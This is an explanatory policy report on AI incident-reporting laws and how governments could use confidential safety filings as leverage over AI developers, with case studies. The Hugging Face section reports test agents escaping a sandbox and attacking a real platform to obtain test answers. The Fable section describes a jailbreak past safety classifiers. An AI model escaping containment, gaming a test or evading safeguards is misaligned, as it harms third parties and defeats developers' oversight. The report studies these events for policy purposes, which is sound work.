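# Government leverage over AI companies from confidential safety information

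## What safety information do AI companies give to governments?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, record what goes wrong and decide how much protection a model needs before release. In the process they learn things that outsiders have little means of finding out. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US federal government have each set up a way for officials to receive some of this information, much of which is never made public.

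A confidential safety filing is any non-public information on capabilities, incidents or risks that a developer gives a government, under a legal duty or by agreement. It gives officials privileged access, meaning knowledge about the company that the public, the courts and its rivals do not have. The concern is that officials could turn this access into informational leverage, meaning concessions they win because of what they know, beyond what their legal powers would have got them. How serious this is depends largely on what companies hand over, and their reporting duties are narrower than the phrase "mandatory incident reporting" suggests.

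AI companies give governments several kinds of safety information. Capability results record how a model performed in tests, such as whether it could find and exploit software flaws or give expert help with a biological weapon. Incident reports describe events in which a model caused damage or evaded its controls. Internal risk assessments set out how dangerous the developer thinks a model is, including while only the developer's own staff use it. Information about safeguards covers filters, monitoring and the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. With early access, officials can run their own tests on an unreleased model and may discover things the developer did not.

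### The channels

The three state laws share most of their wording. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, affiliates included, passed $500 million in the previous year. All three have the same definition of a critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. It covers:

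- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

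A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

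| Channel | Who files | What, and when | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers; only large ones file internal-use summaries | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable police or public-safety authority | Large developers' safety frameworks; a transparency report for each new model; from 2027, a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated incidents |
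| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; internal-use summaries, by default every three months; ownership statement every two years | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | As in California, with the yearly report from 2028; a list of large developers that have filed |
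| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028) | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; regular internal-use summaries; the yearly audit report on request | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also gets incident and audit reports | Frameworks and transparency reports; a high-level summary of each audit |
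| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | A model report before market release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; answers to Commission information requests, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | European AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where managing the risk calls for them |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | Developers that choose to take part | Use of a "covered" model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Federal agencies | No publication duty |

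State filings give governments little information. California's incident report form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use. New York and Illinois have the same form. The internal-use duty requires a developer to summarise "any assessment" it has made, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. The statutes do not prescribe what a summary must contain. A large developer that fails to report in California risks a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue that brings a company within the law.

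Developers mostly disclose capability results publicly. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, though it may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The confidential information consists of the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the redacted material. Nobody can obtain the incident reports through a California records request, as CalMatters (2025) reported, and even the legislators and the governor may receive them with parts redacted as trade secrets.

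New York's new office will have more power than California's to ask for better information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the final amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment lets the office write rules, including rules that require further reporting after an incident. Companies need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets them set a different schedule themselves. Privately held developers must also give the office a list of everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, or did in the previous five years, though this information has little to do with model safety.

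Illinois added an audit requirement in the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, then reports any material departures from the act's requirements and gives a detailed assessment of internal controls. That version also required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state without being asked. Under the signed act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer publishes a high-level summary within 30 days and gives the emergency agency and the Attorney General a copy of the report on request. The incident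 deadlines did not change, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws. They cover similar topics, but European officials can get considerably more detail. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies may also sign the July 2025 Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market, with their risk assessment and their reasons for finding the risk acceptable. Their deadlines for a first incident report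 range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission also gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now formally request documents and information from a developer, fine the developer for a wrong or missing answer, and demand access to the model for an evaluation. These powers matter more than the filing deadlines because officials choose the questions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that some of the answers could in principle reach the US government, since Article 78(5) of the Act allows sharing with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

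AI companies can voluntarily give the US federal government access to their models, but they have no federal duty to report incidents. President Donald Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Department, whose unit CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) evaluates advanced models, has a consulting role.

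The order counts its 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public launch, so the government can get access more than 30 days before the public does. Agencies share their test results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could hand over a model and never learn everything that the NSA found in it.

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Companies still have reasons to join, including a say in who the trusted partners are and credibility with national security agencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The framework made under the order was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter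 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it.

### Whether the White House accord adds a channel

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of control: internal controls on models, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the accord creates no regulatory requirement. The government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

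The steps agreed later don't involve sending findings to the government either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced after officials met the signatories on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

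Officials may still learn safety information by talking to companies. At the December meeting the two sides discussed the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", so someone in government had evidently looked at those discoveries. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on October 4, will also consult AI companies for a report due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies decide what to tell officials in such meetings. Among these American arrangements, a government will have a legal right to obtain only the audits that Illinois can ask to see from 2028.

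### A worked example: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous agent. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's researchers were testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

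Only California's reporting duty was in force at the time. The other two state laws share its definition, so the result under them would have been much the same. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena find each element of that clause arguable. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may just have used every available means to finish the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to bring out hacking skill in a controlled setting, not in an attack on a real company. The hardest element is the "materially increased catastrophic risk", since nearly every gain in capability raises risk somewhat and this incident did little physical or financial harm.

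The case for reporting is stronger than that last point suggests. The statute defines catastrophic risk by three kinds of conduct, and this incident involved two of them, an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control. The incident lacked scale, but the deception clause requires evidence of increased risk and sets no minimum level of harm. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded either that the company had to report the incident or that it didn't, and it is uncomfortable that a reporting duty leaves this open after an event of this kind.

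California was more likely to learn of the breach through the internal-use summaries. Large developers must describe in their public frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". If OpenAI assessed such a risk, it would have had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the assessment in its next filing. The European Code covers the breach more clearly than the state laws do. It requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was hurt. However, OpenAI could have objected that one of the two models was not on the European market.

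According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had filed in California, its 15-day deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after the public learned of the incident. Three of the four items on the form would have repeated OpenAI's own announcement. In the fourth, the reasons the incident qualified, OpenAI would have stated in writing that its models had deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. A government might well find a use for such an admission, but it would have learned little about the breach from it. In July, outside experts were asking how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected them, and whether anything similar had happened before. SB 53 doesn't require companies to answer any of these questions.

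In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No state law required METR's report or OpenAI's own, and both included much more information than a statutory filing.

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not at first know whose agent it was. If OpenAI had filed an incident report with a California agency and told no one else, the agency would have known which company was responsible. It could have passed the report to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the report would have been exempt from the public records law. The public would have had to wait for the agency's first yearly report, in which the law requires incidents to be anonymised. The State of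 California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists that report as due on January 1, 2027.

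## How does knowing a company's secrets give a government bargaining power?

How much bargaining power a government gains from a company's secret depends on what other powers the government can combine it with. A confidential report from OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach would have given California little to bargain with. OpenAI would have met its duty by filing the report, so the state could not have threatened it with the penalty for failing to report. A federal department with the same report could do more, because the federal government buys AI services, controls exports and enforces many other laws.

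Legal authority determines what a government may do to a company, such as sue it, fine it, stop buying from it or restrict its exports. Information affects what the government can prove, where it can direct those measures and what it can reveal. A government can have one without the other. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing democratic governments for very powerful AI, treats better information and wider regulatory authority as separate things to build up.

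The federal government has pressured AI companies with fairly little authority. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials had no specific power to block the model. Transformer argues that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, and that their leverage was the threat of making a poor relationship worse. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) noted in May that federal contracts were another means of influence. By July President Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, but companies faced significant pressure to collaborate, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to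 AI regulation* (2026).

A government can apply all of this pressure without knowing any secrets. Informational leverage is whatever the secrets add.

### Four uses for a secret

The most direct use of a filing is as evidence. A threat to sue gives the government little leverage if the company thinks the government would lose, and investigators who start with nothing may need years of document requests to build a case. An incident report gives them a dated admission, which a consumer protection agency could compare with the company's public claims about the same model. Because the company wrote the report, it knows how strong the evidence is without officials having to explain it. If officials instead test a model through early access and the company hasn't seen the results, it has to guess what they found, and officials can bluff.

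Knowing a company's weaknesses helps officials decide where to apply pressure. An internal-use summary might show that a company relies on one unreleased model for much of its research, or that its monitoring often fails. The measure officials then choose need not relate to safety. In *Governance by Shakedown*, Pollack (2026) analyzes how the Trump administration has pressed universities, law firms and others into deals, and argues that officials often pick targets for their vulnerability. Officials who know a company's weak point can threaten it with a larger loss, even if their legal case is no stronger.

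Officials can also threaten to reveal what they know. If they did, customers might leave, investors might sell, and rivals might learn about an unannounced model. Officials don't need the power to fine or sue to make this threat. It may be illegal, so an official is unlikely to put it in writing, but it works as long as the company fears disclosure. The threat stops working once the information is public.

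Officials who know a company's plans in advance know what to ask for and when. If they know that a developer has already scheduled a month's delay for extra testing, they won't accept a month's delay as a concession. If they know the launch date from early access, they can make their demand when a delay would hurt the company most. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a lab that joins a pre-release testing scheme ships later than one that stays out. Delay is therefore a real disadvantage for a lab.

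### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, a government threatens a firm with an enforcement action that would cost the firm $500 million if it succeeded. The firm's confidential filing would raise the action's chance of success from 10% to 60%. The firm also fears that someone will leak the filing if it refuses the government's demand. It estimates that a leak would then have a 25% chance of happening and would cost it $200 million.

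| Expected cost of refusing | Without the filing | With the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action | 0.1 × $500m = $50m | 0.6 × $500m = $300m |
| Leak | none | 0.25 × $200m = $50m |
| Most the firm would concede | $50m | $350m |

A firm that cares only about its expected losses will accept any demand that costs less than refusing. The most it would concede therefore rises from $50 million to $350 million. Informational leverage is the $300 million difference, of which $250 million comes from the stronger evidence and $50 million from the fear of a leak. The concession could be a payment, a delayed launch or a dropped contract restriction, valued at what it costs the firm.

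This result is the most the firm would agree to. The two sides may settle for less, depending on how well each bargains, and being able to predict the firm's limit helps the government. If officials guessed that the limit was $200 million, they would ask for $200 million and miss out on the other $150 million. Knowing a weak point raises the limit itself. If officials also learned from the filing how to design an action that would cost the firm $600 million, the expected loss from enforcement would be $360 million and the limit would be $410 million.

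The quality of the filing matters most. California's brief incident form would probably help a legal case much less than the filing in this example. If it raised the chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.2, the ceiling would be $150 million and the leverage would be $100 million, with half of that leverage coming from the fear of a leak. The European Commission chooses its own questions, so it could get closer to the example's larger figure.

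### When the firm doubts the government's promise

The example assumes that the government will hold back if the firm concedes. Suppose instead that the firm expects the lawsuit and the leak to be as likely as before, whether or not it concedes. It then loses $350 million on average if it refuses, and $350 million plus the concession if it gives in, so it will concede nothing, however good the evidence against it.

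The government's leverage shrinks in proportion to the firm's doubt that a concession will make the government stop. If the firm sees an even chance that the government will carry on anyway, a concession saves it only half of the expected loss. The most the firm would concede is then $175 million with the filing and $25 million without it, which leaves $150 million of leverage.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) studies this problem in coercion between states, mainly through the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. Even severe and credible threats can fail if the target doesn't believe that compliance will spare it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book on coercion, describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more severe and believable also make its promises less believable. A government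 that has punished several companies harshly looks ready to do so again, even to companies that gave in.

Confidential filings make such promises harder to keep, because a government can't give back what it has learned. It can sign a settlement that ends one lawsuit, but it will still have the filing the following year, when it may want something else. The officials who negotiate the settlement also can't vouch for everyone who has read the document. Suppose the firm trusts the settlement but thinks the chance of a leak will stay at 0.25 whether or not it concedes. It then has no reason to concede anything to avoid a leak, and the ceiling falls to $300 million. Sharing a filing with more offices makes a leak more likely, but it also makes the threat of one less useful, because officials have less control over whether it happens.

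Targets sometimes give in without a reliable promise, though. Eighteen countries had made deals to reduce Trump's emergency tariffs before the Supreme Court struck down the authority behind them. According to Pollack, the administration then turned to other trade statutes and insisted that the countries honour the deals they had made under duress, and so far they have. The deals gave them less security than they had expected, but they still preferred that to a new round of tariffs.

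### The argument over agency threats

American legal scholars were debating informal government pressure on companies long before any AI developer filed a safety report. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defined a threat as a warning, given in a speech, a letter or a private meeting, that an agency may act against something a company is doing or planning, with no binding rule behind it. Most scholars saw such threats as a way for agencies to avoid proper procedure, but Wu defended their use in fast-changing industries where the facts are unclear.

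Wu thought the alternatives to threats were worse in such industries. A formal rule made too early rests on poor information and is likely to last for years. If the agency does nothing, companies settle their habits and business models without any public say. The agency can make a threat quickly and withdraw it if it proves mistaken. Wu found threats much harder to justify in settled industries, and he presumed that threats meant to get around limits set by Congress were abusive.

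Brito's *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) called this a false dilemma. He argued that an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or start making a rule and later stop, and that the law already allows emergency rulemaking. In his view, officials who know too little to write a good rule can't make a good threat either, and mistaken threats still do harm because threats are meant to change behaviour. His broadest objection was to government by personal discretion, because companies can't plan around demands that aren't in any published rule.

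Brito made good use of Wu's own examples. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month Madison River agreed to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. When the FCC later applied the principles that grew out of the speech to another provider, a federal appeals court held that it had no jurisdiction over that provider's internet service. The threat had worked on Madison River even though its legal basis was weak.

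Drug companies that receive warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are in a position closer to that of AI companies. The FDA has sometimes advised government purchasers not to buy from a company until it resolved the complaint in the letter. Since the federal government is the largest buyer of prescription drugs, the company could seldom afford to resist. If the company sued, the FDA argued that a warning letter came too early in the process for a court to review.

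Another reply is that threats can become outdated. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, found that the FDA had approached computerised medical devices much as Wu recommended, and that its informal positions had not kept up with changes in computing. By contrast, the FCC turned its early threats about the internet into binding rules. Cortez concluded that an agency should use threats only as a short step towards binding action.

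Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of an uncertain industry, and a rule written for the models of early 2025 would have become outdated. But his defence of private threats is weakest when a government has leverage because of what it knows about a company. He thought such threats especially useful when an agency doesn't know the facts about a company. An agency with the company's risk assessments knows many of them, so it has less excuse for avoiding a formal case. It may still be unsure where the technology is going, which justifies caution about general rules but not a private demand on one firm. Filings also weaken Brito's point about ignorant regulators, but they strengthen his objection to personal discretion because the public can check neither the demand nor the evidence behind it.

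Recent government actions support the critics. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes how the Federal Trade Commission warned Apple about how it selects news and pressed payment networks about customers whom banks refuse to serve. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the White House's plans to test frontier models similarly fear that officials could use approval to censor models or extract other favours.

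Pollack distinguishes this sort of pressure from ordinary law enforcement, which also singles out companies and often ends in a settlement. Enforcers normally investigate before they punish, choose targets by evidence of a violation and ask for a remedy that fits it. In what he calls a shakedown, officials use a legal pretext to impose or threaten harm, then offer relief in return for concessions that have little to do with the pretext. The results often look like voluntary agreements. One example is Columbia University's settlement with the administration, which *regulation by deal comes to higher ed* (2025) called "regulation by deal." By this standard, a government that used an incident report to make a developer fix the fault would be enforcing the law, but using the report to make the developer drop a limit on military use would be a shakedown.

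### The counterfactual test

A government that holds a company's filing may win a concession for reasons other than the filing. The counterfactual test is whether the demand would have succeeded without the confidential information. If it would have, informational leverage played no part, however unfair the demand was.

A confidential filing can change whether a firm agrees to one demand but not another. In the invented example, the firm would agree to a $40 million demand with or without the filing, because refusing would cost it $50 million even without the filing. It would agree to a $200 million demand only because of the filing.

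Threats that do damage before any court has ruled make the test harder to pass. Suppose the government's announcement alone frightens away customers and costs the firm $150 million, whether or not the legal action later succeeds. The ceiling is then $200 million without the filing and $500 million with it. Informational leverage is still $300 million, but the government can now get $180 million without using any secret. If an official mentions the filing while demanding that sum, the firm may well mistakenly believe that it gave in because of the filing.

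Trump's targeting of law firms in 2025 shows that a government can win large concessions without using a firm's secrets. His executive orders suspended the firms' security clearances, restricted their access to government buildings and put their clients' federal contracts under review. Paul Weiss settled within a week for $40 million in free legal work. Eight other firms settled before Trump had targeted them, bringing the total to nearly $1 billion in promised services. In Pollack's account, the orders and the fear of them produced these deals, and confidential filings had no role.

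The White House's request about Mythos is a less clear case. NSA staff were testing the model at about that time, so the government had some private knowledge of it. But Transformer attributed the government's leverage to its bad relationship with Anthropic, which was publicly known. To show that the private knowledge gave the government leverage, one would need evidence that officials asked for more, or that Anthropic was readier to agree, because of something NSA staff had found.

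Evidence that a company made a concession because a government knew its secrets will usually be scarce. It might be a demand that refers to a fact found only in a confidential filing, or an internal memo that links the filing to the demand. A careful official can avoid leaving either. For example, an official who reads in a filing that a safeguard fails could ask an outside laboratory to test it, then confront the company with the result. The result would look independent even though the official learned from the filing what to test. A company that gives in quietly also has its own reasons to say nothing. A lack of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that governments don't use secrets this way, but anyone who claims that a particular concession came from a secret still has to prove it.

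### What limits the leverage

Companies usually know more about their models than officials do, because they run the training, see the failures first and write the filings. A company that fears how officials will use a filing can put less in it. Officials may also lack the staff to use what they get. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every model under the 90-day testing window proposed in an earlier draft of the June order, and noted that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period. A developer's staff also have skills they have never written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard connects this tacit knowledge with the limits of government coercion.

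A company can also go to court, where speed matters. Four of the law firms sued, won temporary relief within days and later won permanent injunctions. Anthropic had a more mixed result when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It won a preliminary injunction, but months later the Pentagon still had not added the company to the list of those approved for classified networks. Courts protect companies best against threats with a weak legal basis. A filing that contains evidence of a violation strengthens the government's case, so litigation helps least with the most damaging secrets, unless the law bars officials from using them.

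A company's option to move abroad also limits the government's bargaining power. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports comments made in June about American export controls by Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. She said that companies could adapt to narrow rules but that sweeping ones risked driving innovation offshore. In the invented example, suppose the firm could escape the enforcement action by moving the affected work abroad for $200 million. The leak could still happen, so leaving would cost $250 million in all, and the firm would concede no more than that to stay. Moving is less practical for a real frontier developer, because data centres are slow to build and many of its customers and staff would stay behind.

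The government's need for AI makes its larger threats less believable. Even after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, the White House was reportedly drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos. *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels 2012) calls sanctions "regulatory nukes" if they are so drastic that an agency is politically unable to use them except in extreme situations. If the firm in the example thought there was only a 50% chance that the government would sue after a refusal, its ceiling would fall from $350 million to $200 million, and the leverage from $300 million to $175 million. A filing that described a serious danger could also make a drastic threat more believable, by giving officials a public-safety reason for a step that Congress and voters would otherwise reject.

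## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models three days after their release. Officials acted after learning of a weakness in one model's safeguards. They lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after Anthropic promised the government more access and information. This is the most complete known case of officials using safety information to pressure an AI company, but the information came from Amazon, not a confidential filing.

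### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations that use such models to find software weaknesses before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help.

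The government knew the release was coming. US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and that they had not objected. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for President Trump's June 2 order on frontier models, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

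Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad after the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and a dispute over Glasswing had since made them worse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive an earlier version of Mythos. The administration approved the list, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

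Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to hurt the company. It also may not have tested Fable entirely on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

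A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off worldwide.

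### The private letter and its legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish its order. Bloomberg obtained and published it on June 16, and it was an "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses, usually through published rules. With an "is informed" letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment.

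The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. Lutnick cited a rule on exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He warned of an unacceptable risk that such services would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain why he thought so, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

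The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

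The government could reply that access might amount to a slow release, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the possibility of a second reply, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. The Harvard essay expresses doubt about both. BIS does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. The second reply is doubtful because Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

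Rozenshtein still considered the authority plausible, and more plausible than the Pentagon's authority for its supply-chain label. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." Four House members from both parties asked in a letter whether the department had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for letters like the department's (S&P Global, 2026).

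These doubts helped Anthropic little in June. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on June 23, but Anthropic had complied within hours of the order and was negotiating. Anthropic could not easily wait for a court to rule, because a model with hundreds of millions of users was offline and the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

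Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

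Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the technique only got past the classifiers on requests within that margin and never gave access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

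Administration officials complained at least as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding led to the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything and got no details in the first call.

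Several of the central claims come from only one side:

| Claim | Who makes it | What supports or contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Older models could reproduce what Fable did in Amazon's tests | Anthropic | Security expert Katie Moussouris, who got Amazon's report from Anthropic, said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Anthropic's own figure |
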